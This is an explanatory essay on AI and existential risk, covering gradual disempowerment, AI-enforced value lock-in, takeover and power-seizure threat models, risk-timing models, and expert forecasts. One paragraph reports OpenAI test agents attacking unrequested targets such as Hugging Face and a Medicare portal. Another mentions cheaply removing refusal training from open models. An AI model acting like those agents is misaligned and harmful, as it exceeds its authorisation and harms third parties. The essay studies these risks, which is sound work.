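People might lose control without a rebellion or a coup. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI does nearly all the work, this dependence weakens. Companies that leave decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, AI produces most of what people read and watch, and officials rely on automated advice that they can't check. Each change makes the next one easier, until people have no practical way to reverse course.

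Oil states provide some evidence for this mechanism. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and many of them are authoritarian. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that already work well can sometimes survive the loss of the dependence that helped create them.

Jedlička accepts that Kulveit and colleagues are right to look beyond technology to culture, politics and the economy, but objects that they include feedback that worsens the danger and leave out feedback that would slow it down. In their scenario, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas workers and voters who see what is happening would probably organise. People also react to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is about to. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence could start a political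 upheaval before anyone builds it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

The objection is a reason to think a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, and the American campaigns against data centres are a small example of the resistance he has in mind. But he doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. Strikes work because employers need the workers, so they would lose most of their force once AI could do the same jobs. Opposition would therefore have to come early, when the harm is still hard to see, as Collingridge found with other technologies. A violent struggle could also give a small group a reason or an excuse to seize power.

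Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for cases where people have lost both their influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of getting it back. Handing work to AI doesn't by itself meet that definition. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can switch back to the old system, but a country whose machines run the army, courts and elections might not be able to.

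### What could make an outcome last?

No human regime has lasted for ever, so anyone who predicts permanent tyranny has to explain what would be different. The fullest attempt is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which MacAskill's essay builds on. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) They argue that a society can be locked in even while it keeps changing, if one event has greatly narrowed where that society can end up.

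**Goals that can be copied without drift.** Human institutions change because each generation understands their rules a little differently. Forethought's essay describes how a dominant power could use AI to avoid this:

1. It trains an AI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it.
2. It makes every police and military machine obey that constitution, and has them stop anyone from building machines that don't.
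3. It stores copies of the AI in many places.
4. It regularly wakes an original copy to check that the working versions still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. The copying itself is fairly easy. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given place between checks, and the errors are independent, the chance that two copies go wrong in that place is about three in a trillion, so an error in one copy can almost always be corrected from the other two.

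Technology could let rulers keep power without ever dying of old age. Stalin's death in 1953 led quickly to changes in Soviet policy. If he had made an AI that closely imitated him, copies of it could have filled the government and the army and never aged. Medicine that stopped ageing might have a similar effect, and it would also give rulers a stronger selfish reason to keep power, because they could enjoy it for much longer.

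Machines loyal to a ruler could replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. Eventually these machines might have little to do, because a regime that could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children, could fill the world with citizens who sincerely approved of it. People could also make their own beliefs permanent, like the zealot in MacAskill's example who makes his faith immune to any evidence. Even without a dictator, a generation's moral errors might never be corrected if every generation could design the next one's values.

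Foreign conquest has ended many regimes, and competition has forced others to reform. A world government would have no foreign rivals to conquer it or force it to reform. Several powers could also divide the world permanently if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks widespread settlement of space could plausibly give defence that advantage, and whoever settled a star system first might then keep it indefinitely.

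A regime doesn't need all of this at the start. It might be secure for ten years and use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power falls fast enough from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the regime has a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, a little over 10,000 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

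MacAskill thinks lasting effects of this kind are reasonably likely to begin within the lifetimes of people now alive. By his estimate, events this century will remove about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. That estimate is a personal judgement, but he has better support for the claim that people would try to cause such effects. For example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

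### Why lock-in might fail

Many regimes that were meant to last forever didn't, which is a reason to doubt that any could. MacAskill replies with the example of a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. The example shows that a long period of change can end, but not that society resembles a roulette wheel, which has friction and a fixed set of slots.

A perfect copy of a goal can also give bad guidance in a world its makers never imagined. An AI from the regime's first century would have to apply the regime's constitution to beings and technologies that did not exist when it was trained. It might do so in a way that would have horrified the founders, who would then have lost control of what the copies preserved.

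Identical guards may share the same weakness. Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor propose putting the same superintelligent guardian on every spacecraft that leaves the solar system, and Forethought lists "correlated failure" among the drawbacks they discuss. The calculation about three copies assumed independent errors, but a trick that let a rebel fool one guardian would fool every copy. A regime could avoid this by using several designs, but they might disagree with one another.

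An immortal ruler can still be killed or betrayed. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might also later give up power or reconsider their values, but he thinks dictators are less likely to reflect deeply on their values because they don't have to listen to anyone who disagrees.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one power could permanently lock in its values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to MacAskill's 2022 book, he says the power would have to keep its own values stable and also impose them everywhere. The only route he sees to this is a sudden leap by one AI system, which he thinks unlikely. If AI improves more gradually, he expects many systems and countries to compete, and competition to keep changing their values. Expanding into space first might not help a single power much either. Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse estimate a roughly 85% chance that it would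 bring a large lead that others could still recover from, and only about a 5% chance of a decisive strategic advantage.

Hanson's objection is strongest against a single world regime. It is weaker against AI-enforced treaties, which could let several powers lock in an arrangement, and weaker still against gradual disempowerment, where competition itself causes people to lose influence.

He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years, so its rule would not be permanent. By the same reasoning, a tyranny that fell after 10,000 years and left humanity's prospects intact would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, although about 400 generations would have lived under it.

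## Would superintelligence end the danger or prolong it?

Humanity can expect a very long future only if the risk of its destruction falls over time. Some people expect superintelligence to lower this risk, and others think it would keep producing new dangers.

### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A **state risk** accumulates as long as the world stays in a certain condition. The longer a soldier keeps his head above the parapet, the more likely a sniper is to hit him. Asteroids and natural pandemics are state risks, and so is nuclear war among states with no authority above them. A **step risk** comes from a single transition and ends when the transition does. A soldier crossing a minefield doesn't halve the danger by running twice as fast. Bostrom thought the creation of superintelligence might be a step risk if it happened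 quickly, because the danger would depend on how well people had prepared rather than on how long the change took.

A state risk of 0.2% a year takes about 53 years to add up to 10%, so a transition that carried a one-off risk of 10% and ended the state risk for good would lower the total risk over any longer period. Superintelligence could be such a transition on the destroyer route. On the inventor route, the transition may leave a new state risk behind. For example, if an AI system finds a cheap way to make a plague, the method still exists after the transition.

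According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. The post summarises an objection by Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10<sup>22</sup> stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so something must stop nearly all stars from producing one. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, it probably isn't hostile superintelligence, since an AI that took over its planet could spread just as visibly. Dangers that come before superintelligence would then be greater than Bostrom thought. But humanity may already have passed the obstacle, and an AI could destroy its makers without spreading to other stars.

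### The time of perils

Carl Sagan wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that some planetary civilisations learn what they must not do and pass safely through "the time of perils", while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period. Ord calls this period the Precipice and dates its start to the first atomic test in 1945. He thinks it can't last many centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or succumb to it.

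The time of perils hypothesis is that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. People who accept that risk is high now often do so because technology has become so destructive. But future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will keep rising.

### Why later risk decides the value of acting now

It seems obvious that the more dangerous this century is, the more good it does to make it safer. David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, shows in *High risk, low reward* that this is false if the danger never falls. His simplest model, which comes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected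 value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

If someone removes all of this century's risk but can't change the risk in later centuries, people are certain to live through this century, which is worth v, and they start the next one with the same prospects they have today, worth V. The total is v + V, so removing the risk adds exactly v, whatever r is. When r is 20%, the expected future grows from four centuries to five, and when r is 0.1%, it grows from 999 to 1,000. A higher risk makes the rescue more likely to be needed, but it also gives the people rescued a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel.

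One extra century is an enormous benefit, but it is much smaller than the benefit claimed by many writers, who hold that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, fighting poverty. In this model, an action that cut this century's risk by a trillionth would add a trillionth of a century. If ten billion people live in that century, this is worth about a hundredth of one person's life. Lifting a few people out of poverty could easily do more good.

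Thorstad tries several ways to restore the larger claim. One is to assume that each century is worth more than the last, with value growing as the square of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5v when r is 20% and about 5 million v when r is 0.02%, so growth helps mainly for people who think the risk is already low. Another is to cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, which sounds far more ambitious but adds only five-ninths of v when r is 20%.

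The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one.

1. Once this century is over, the future is worth 999v.
2. If humanity survives this century, it gets that future and this century too, or 1,000v.
3. The chance of surviving is 80%, so the expected value today is 800v.
4. Removing this century's risk raises it to 1,000v, a gain of 200v.

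The gain depends on how long the danger lasts and how far the risk then falls. The table uses Thorstad's formula to give the value, in centuries of human life, of removing all of this century's risk, assuming the risk stays at 20% until the danger passes.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 3.6 | 1 |
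| 0.1% | 200 | 160 | 28 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 269 | 1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can expect a long life afterward, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time left. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and to actions whose effects last for different lengths of time.

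The mathematics is sound, but it supports critics of existential-risk work less than it may seem to. Nobody knows whether the risk will fall, and someone who is unsure should average over the possibilities. A person who gives a 10% chance to the scenario worth 200v and a 90% chance to a risk that never falls should value removing this century's risk at about 21v. A 1% chance that later risk drops to one in a million per century would by itself be worth about 2,000v. The case for overriding priority then depends on a small chance of an immense future, and many philosophers distrust arguments of that form. The ordinary case for prevention does not depend on such an argument, because a 20% chance that everyone now alive will be killed is reason enough to spend a lot of money. Thorstad accepts that some prevention may be well worth its cost for the sake of people alive today.

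### What could make the risk fall?

Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false" in a 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. The later version says only that the hypothesis is not well supported. Both versions examine three things that might lower the risk.

Sagan hoped for wisdom, and Ord compares humanity to a young person who will grow more prudent and patient. Thorstad replies that neither explains how wisdom or prudence would reduce the risk so much so quickly. For example, if greater unity led a country with 5% of the world's people to care equally about everyone, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. He thinks the hypothesis needs a far bigger change.

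Wealth, rather than superintelligence, might end the danger. In a 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people who are already rich gain little from consuming more and have more to lose by dying, so they shift money towards safety. Risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas the dangers people fear most come from new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend their money optimally, but countries tend to leave one another to pay for global safety.

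The last candidate is space settlement. It would protect humanity from an asteroid, but a hostile superintelligence that had conquered Earth, or a group that had released a plague there, could probably reach a colony on Mars.

Thorstad discusses superintelligence only in a footnote, where he says that it might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting the world under a single authority able to manage the risks, but that the subject is too large for the paper. This is a big gap, since many people who expect later risk to be low expect it because of superintelligence.

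#### The hope for aligned superintelligence

Superintelligence could help prevent wars by overcoming some of the obstacles to agreement that Fearon described. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two governments could each give their secrets to an AI negotiator. The negotiators would work out a deal, report only its terms and forget everything else, so neither government would have to reveal its strength to the other.

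Similar methods could help detect weapons. AI inspectors like those Hendrycks and colleagues propose for data centres could also check biological laboratories, which would weaken the American objection that inspections might expose companies' secrets. Superintelligence could also design defences. If robots made clean-air equipment cheaply, for example, governments could afford to put it in every building. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that richer societies have generally spent more on safety and fought fewer wars.

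All of this could reduce the risk substantially, but getting it down to 0.1% a century would be very hard. That is about one chance in 100,000 each year, close to the probable upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated for extinction from natural causes. The combined risk from all human-made dangers would have to fall to about that level and stay there. A world government with complete surveillance might achieve this, but it would create a serious danger of lock-in.

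### Recipes for ruin

Michael Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" are simple instructions for causing catastrophic damage at low cost. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that aligning AI systems would not protect the world from such recipes, because the danger comes from the facts a system discovers and not from the system itself.

1. Benefits come from deep understanding. To design a good gene therapy, for instance, researchers need to know how a virus can carry genes into the body without the immune system destroying it.
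2. People who can control something well enough to improve it can usually also make it worse.
3. Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but someone else can remove that training or build a system without it.

Nielsen's main precedent is physics. Quantum mechanics made modern electronics and much of modern medicine possible, and it also underlies nuclear weapons. He doesn't see how people could have had the benefits without the danger.

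For the third step he points to Evo 2, an AI model that the Arc Institute trained on about 128,000 genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, and as a result the model performs very badly on human viruses. But they released it openly, and they warn that further training might undo the precaution. In a separate study, a group including the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars making an open language model much more helpful to a would-be attacker.

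Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also expects unrestricted systems to be easier to build than restricted ones, because "Understand the world as well as possible" is a clear goal that stays the same. Restricting a system requires deciding which truths are too dangerous to reveal. That is a matter of social agreement, and armies, companies and open-source developers will draw the line in different places.

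Nielsen wants protection against the products of superintelligence to work like protection against fire. People rely on fire-resistant materials, alarms, building codes and fire brigades rather than trying to make matches that can't burn down houses. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these protections by 2014. Nielsen warns that companies won't supply enough protection of this kind. A firm has good reason to make its own chatbot behave safely, but little reason to pay to protect other people's buildings from germs it didn't design.

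Nielsen thinks there may be "dominant" recipes that no defence could stop, whichever inventions came first. The only protection against such a recipe would be never to discover it. One example would be an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He finds this implausible, but takes some form of self-copying machine more seriously.

#### How strong is Nielsen's argument?

Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin, and Nielsen admits that he believes they exist largely because of a physicist's sense of how much in nature remains undiscovered. He argues that better evidence is hard to produce because any recipe a person can describe today could be found without superintelligence, and people who think they have a convincing example are rightly reluctant to publish it. These reasons explain why the evidence is missing, but they don't show that such recipes exist.

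The comparison with matches is also imperfect because anyone can buy a match, while the most capable AI runs in data centres that only a few organisations can afford. Governments could therefore control who uses it and for what, but that control would weaken as costs fell. If the price of running a given model keeps dropping tenfold a year, a system that costs a billion dollars to run would cost a thousand dollars six years later. So alignment would give people time to build protection, and the value of that time would depend on how much they built.

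Nielsen thinks the best reply is that police, DNA screening and other institutions would contain such dangers, with help from superintelligence. He agrees that people have dealt with the early problems of thousands of inventions this way. But he worries that institutions would be too slow, which is premise 4.

He concludes that civilisation will have to solve the alignment problem "over and over again", because even a society of machines would face new dangers from its own inventions. If he is right, no single transition will end the danger, though the risk could still fall. Airlines have never solved safety once and for all, but deaths per passenger have dropped about fiftyfold in 50 years. However, they did this by learning from crashes, which isn't possible with extinction.

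### Which problems can wait for superintelligence?

MacAskill and Moorhouse deny that alignment decides everything, but they accept that some problems can wait. A chemist who searches for drugs by hand today will add little if AI soon does the work far faster. They also expect advanced nanotechnology to arrive late enough that most preparation for it can be postponed.

Other problems would arrive before superintelligence could prevent them. AI good enough to help design a pathogen may exist before AI good enough to organise a worldwide defence. A small group might also use AI of middling ability to seize a country. It would then control the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could use them to restore the old government.

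Some problems arrive late, but the chance to deal with them closes early:

- **Precedents.** The Outer Space Treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The rules that governments are now making for autonomous weapons could similarly decide how large drone armies become.
- **Delays.** Officials take years to learn a subject, and elected leaders usually stay in office for years. The people in charge when superintelligence arrives will mostly be people chosen beforehand.
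- **Ignorance of who will win.** The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future wealth to a one-in-five chance of having all of it. They could agree to share while neither knows who will win, but the winner would no longer have a reason to agree.

The last of these is the most interesting and the hardest to use. A promise made before anyone knows who will win still has to hold afterward, so it faces Fearon's commitment problem. Early talks could produce the deal, but someone would also have to build a way to enforce it.

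Removing obstacles to the use of AI in government could also make AI's help available months sooner, when time is shortest. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance how an AI adviser should behave, including whether it should help a politician who seeks only personal advantage.

The argument from early arrival is strongest for engineered pathogens, which need the least further invention. Preparing for more distant problems is less certain to help, since people may prepare for the wrong ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that hardly anyone in 1925 could have foreseen most of the century's main challenges. This favours preparations useful against many dangers, such as better forecasting and officials who understand the technology.

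### How large is the risk?

In the best-known estimate, from *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with one in ten from unaligned AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 10,000 from all natural causes. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. Both figures come from people who had chosen to study the subject.

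The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether debate would bring people with different backgrounds together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events in the near future, and 80 were experts, mostly on the dangers in question. They spent months exchanging arguments. These were their median forecasts for 2100:

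| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 20% | 9% |

The two groups were much closer on catastrophe than on extinction, so part of their disagreement was about whether anyone would survive, which is premise 5. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 9% is a high chance of a catastrophe worse than the Second World War.

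Each group has a weakness. People who already fear a technology are more likely to become experts on its dangers, and about four in ten of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within a year or two, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

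Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have since been resolved. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more, which is a reason to give less weight to their very low estimate of the risk from AI. But across all the resolved questions neither group was clearly more accurate, and people who had predicted well in the short term were no more or less worried about extinction than the others.

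A larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was between 5% and 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Most of them build AI rather than study its dangers, so the fact that worried people are more likely to work on risk can't fully explain the experts' concern in the tournament. But building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on society.

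The institute later had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss their differences for eight weeks. The worried group's median chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding and lack of information evidently explained very little of the gap. The groups were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included severe, lasting harm short of extinction, at roughly 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. So the sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well, but they mostly expected slower change and more time to respond.

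## Is it safer to reach superintelligence sooner or later?

Waiting for superintelligence leaves people exposed for longer to wars, engineered plagues and other dangers that it might remove, but hurrying risks launching it before researchers know how to make it safe. Economists and philosophers have built several models to estimate how much delay is worthwhile.

### The simplest timing model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model that has one state risk and one step risk. The state risk is a background hazard, h, the chance each year that humanity destroys itself while it waits. The step risk, P, is the chance that superintelligence causes extinction when people launch it. Safety research reduces P at a proportional rate s, and a successful launch ends all danger permanently.

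1. Another year of waiting lowers the step risk by about sP.
2. It also adds a chance h that humanity dies out first. This is a loss only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is h(1 − P).
3. Waiting pays as long as sP is larger than h(1 − P). Survival is therefore most likely if the launch comes when h = sP/(1 − P).

Suppose the step risk starts at 10% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year.

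| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Step risk at launch | Chance of surviving both dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23 years | 1% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 7 years | 5% | 92% |
| 1% | 1 year | 9% | 90% |

An immediate launch would give a 90% chance of survival in every row. Waiting therefore helps a great deal if the background hazard is fairly low, but hardly at all if it is very high. If the hazard is above about 1.1% a year, people should launch at once.

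Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply that everything except AI carries an existential risk of roughly 7% over the next century, or 0.07% a year. That would justify waiting about 27 years, but the risk may rise in the meantime. If AI short of superintelligence made pathogens much easier to design and raised the risk to 1% a year, the best wait would shrink to one year, unless people used the time to build defences.

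The model also assumes that superintelligence removes the background danger. If that danger stayed as high as before, as it might if Nielsen is right about recipes for ruin, launching would add a step risk without making anyone safer.

Governments may also wrongly use their own hazard instead of humanity's. A government that puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year would launch at a step risk of 9%, even if humanity as a whole faced a hazard of 0.1% a year and would do best to wait until the step risk fell to 1%.

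### When faster growth is safer

Binder's model takes the background hazard as given. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell let it depend on the level of technology. In their model, faster growth can raise the risk in each year and still lower the total risk, because people spend fewer years at each dangerous level of technology.

Suppose people need 100 years to get through a dangerous period of technological development, and each year carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is about 10%. If the growth rate doubles, they get through in 50 years. Even if the yearly risk rises to 0.15%, the total falls to about 7%. Faster growth also makes people richer sooner, and people give up consumption for safety more readily as they get richer, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier model.

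Three changes to the assumptions can reverse the result:

- **Speed itself is dangerous.** If doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly risk, the total goes up. In the example, a yearly risk of 0.3% at double speed gives a total of 14%.
- **Policy lags behind.** The model's governments buy safety when it is worth the price. If a treaty or a vaccine programme takes ten years however fast technology moves, faster growth leaves people unprotected through more of the dangerous stretch.
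- **The danger never passes.** If advanced technology stays dangerous, people who reach it sooner spend more years at risk.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration could do more harm than good if policy is bad enough or if speed raises risk directly enough. Premise 4 implies that the transition to superintelligence would be such a case. Their model therefore supports ordinary economic growth more strongly than it supports compressing a century of invention into a decade.

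#### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considered how much extinction risk people should accept to become richer. In his main example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year that people use it. They can stop at any time and keep their gains. At the start, they value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year.

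Another year of AI gains them 10% of their consumption and costs them 1% of the value of their lives. They should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value:

- If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should use AI for 40 years. Their incomes would be 55 times as high, and they would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction.
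- If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a total risk of about 4%.

Both assumptions about money are plausible, so economic growth alone doesn't give a clear answer. Bostrom points out that the total risk worth accepting in Jones's model rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates, and his own paper is mainly about that possibility.

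### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will certainly die without treatment. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which some writers use. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing, and to help prevent wars and counter new weapons.

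#### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it.

1. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average.
2. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. Someone who kept that death rate for ever would live about 1/0.0007, or 1,400, more years on average.
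3. If a launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise gives people those 1,400 years, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40.
4. So x must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

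The 97% figure applies only if the alternative is never to launch at all. People may be able to launch more safely later, so the figure shouldn't be treated as an acceptable risk for a real launch.

#### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows for delay. It gives the people now alive a constant yearly death rate of m<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 before launch and m<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 after a successful one. As in Binder's model, safety research reduces the step risk at a rate s. Expected lifespan is then longest if people launch once the step risk has fallen to

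(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + s)

If the step risk is already lower than this, they should launch immediately. The formula gives these waits:

| Step risk today | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
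| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes the most sense when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. Waiting gains little if research makes almost no progress, and a long wait is unnecessary if research quickly removes most of the risk.

Discounting, or counting future years for less than present ones, usually favours a longer wait because most of the extra years are far away. With a discount rate of 3% a year, someone facing a 20% step risk that falls by 10% a year should wait about 2.6 years, compared with eight months without discounting. But if life after a successful launch would be twice as good, the same person should launch immediately. When the improvement is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life soon.

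Bostrom also considers people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Accounting for this reluctance lengthens the waits somewhat, but they remain modest in most cases.

#### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In these calculations safety improves at a steady rate, but Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after developers build AGI and before they deploy it. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have it, they can test it in confinement and use it to help with their research. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that.

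Bostrom sums up the best plan in this version as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It usually means pausing for a few months to a few years once AGI exists. It can even mean hurrying to reach AGI, because each month of research reduces the risk more after that point.

If nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, he concludes that developers should test it, then launch soon if it keeps passing or wait if it keeps failing. The tests in his model can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

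The advice to hurry assumes that developers can keep a finished system safely contained during a pause, and events in 2026 make this doubtful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, while OpenAI was still testing them. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was also internal. If a system can do serious harm during testing, people face part of the step risk before the pause begins.

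### Whose interests count?

Bostrom stresses that his paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later, for future work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

This choice largely determines the answer. Bostrom's formula has nearly the same form as Binder's, in which people should launch once the step risk falls to h/(h + s). But Binder's background hazard is the extinction of humanity, and Bostrom's is the death of each person from any cause, including old age. If safety improves at 10% a year, a yearly extinction hazard of 0.1% implies launching at a step risk of 1%, while Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% implies launching at 19%. Starting from a step risk of 10%, people should therefore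 wait 23 years using the extinction hazard and not at all using Bostrom's death rate.

From an impersonal point of view, ordinary deaths are bad but don't threaten the human future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that on a standard utilitarian view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two papers are compatible because their calculations include different people.

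Even for people now alive, the 2026 model seems to exaggerate the harm from a short delay. A death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 205 million deaths in the next year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the population. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but many people are young and will die decades from now. At the actual rate, someone who faced a 10% step risk that fell by 10% a year should wait about four years instead of launching at once. The death rate will rise as today's population ages, so this correction supports short delays better than very long ones.

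Critics have also objected that the calculation leaves out consent. A heart patient decides about their own operation, but a few companies or governments would be deciding for eight billion people, many of whom might refuse. The calculation also leaves out what existing people care about beyond their own lifespans. Bostrom replies that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since the old may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want to hurry for their grandparents'. His reply doesn't address the common wish for humanity to continue, which would favour more caution.

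Another objection is that launching superintelligence could lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the machines. Bostrom's step risk covers only extinction. He notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, in which case people could accept a higher risk of misalignment. This follows only if the survivors' lives are worth living.

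Superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch and face less total mortality than in ten years at today's rates. Faster progress in ordinary medicine would therefore make it easier to delay superintelligence.

Different people would also choose different dates. The old and the sick may not survive a delay, and the poor have more to gain from abundance, so Bostrom thinks these groups should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people should. On his view, giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore shortens the ideal delay, though it would not if extinction counted mainly as a loss to future generations.

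### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom says that his models do not on their own support any particular policy, partly because nobody can simply choose a launch date. He lists many ways in which a pause could backfire:

- It could come too early, achieve nothing and make people less willing to pause later.
- Development could move to secret military projects or less careful countries.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
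- Governments could build a dangerous system of control in order to enforce it.
- A temporary pause could become a permanent ban.

The last danger partly reflects human psychology. Officials who have decided on a launch might keep postponing it because it frightens them, just as someone who has decided to swim may keep putting off getting into cold water.

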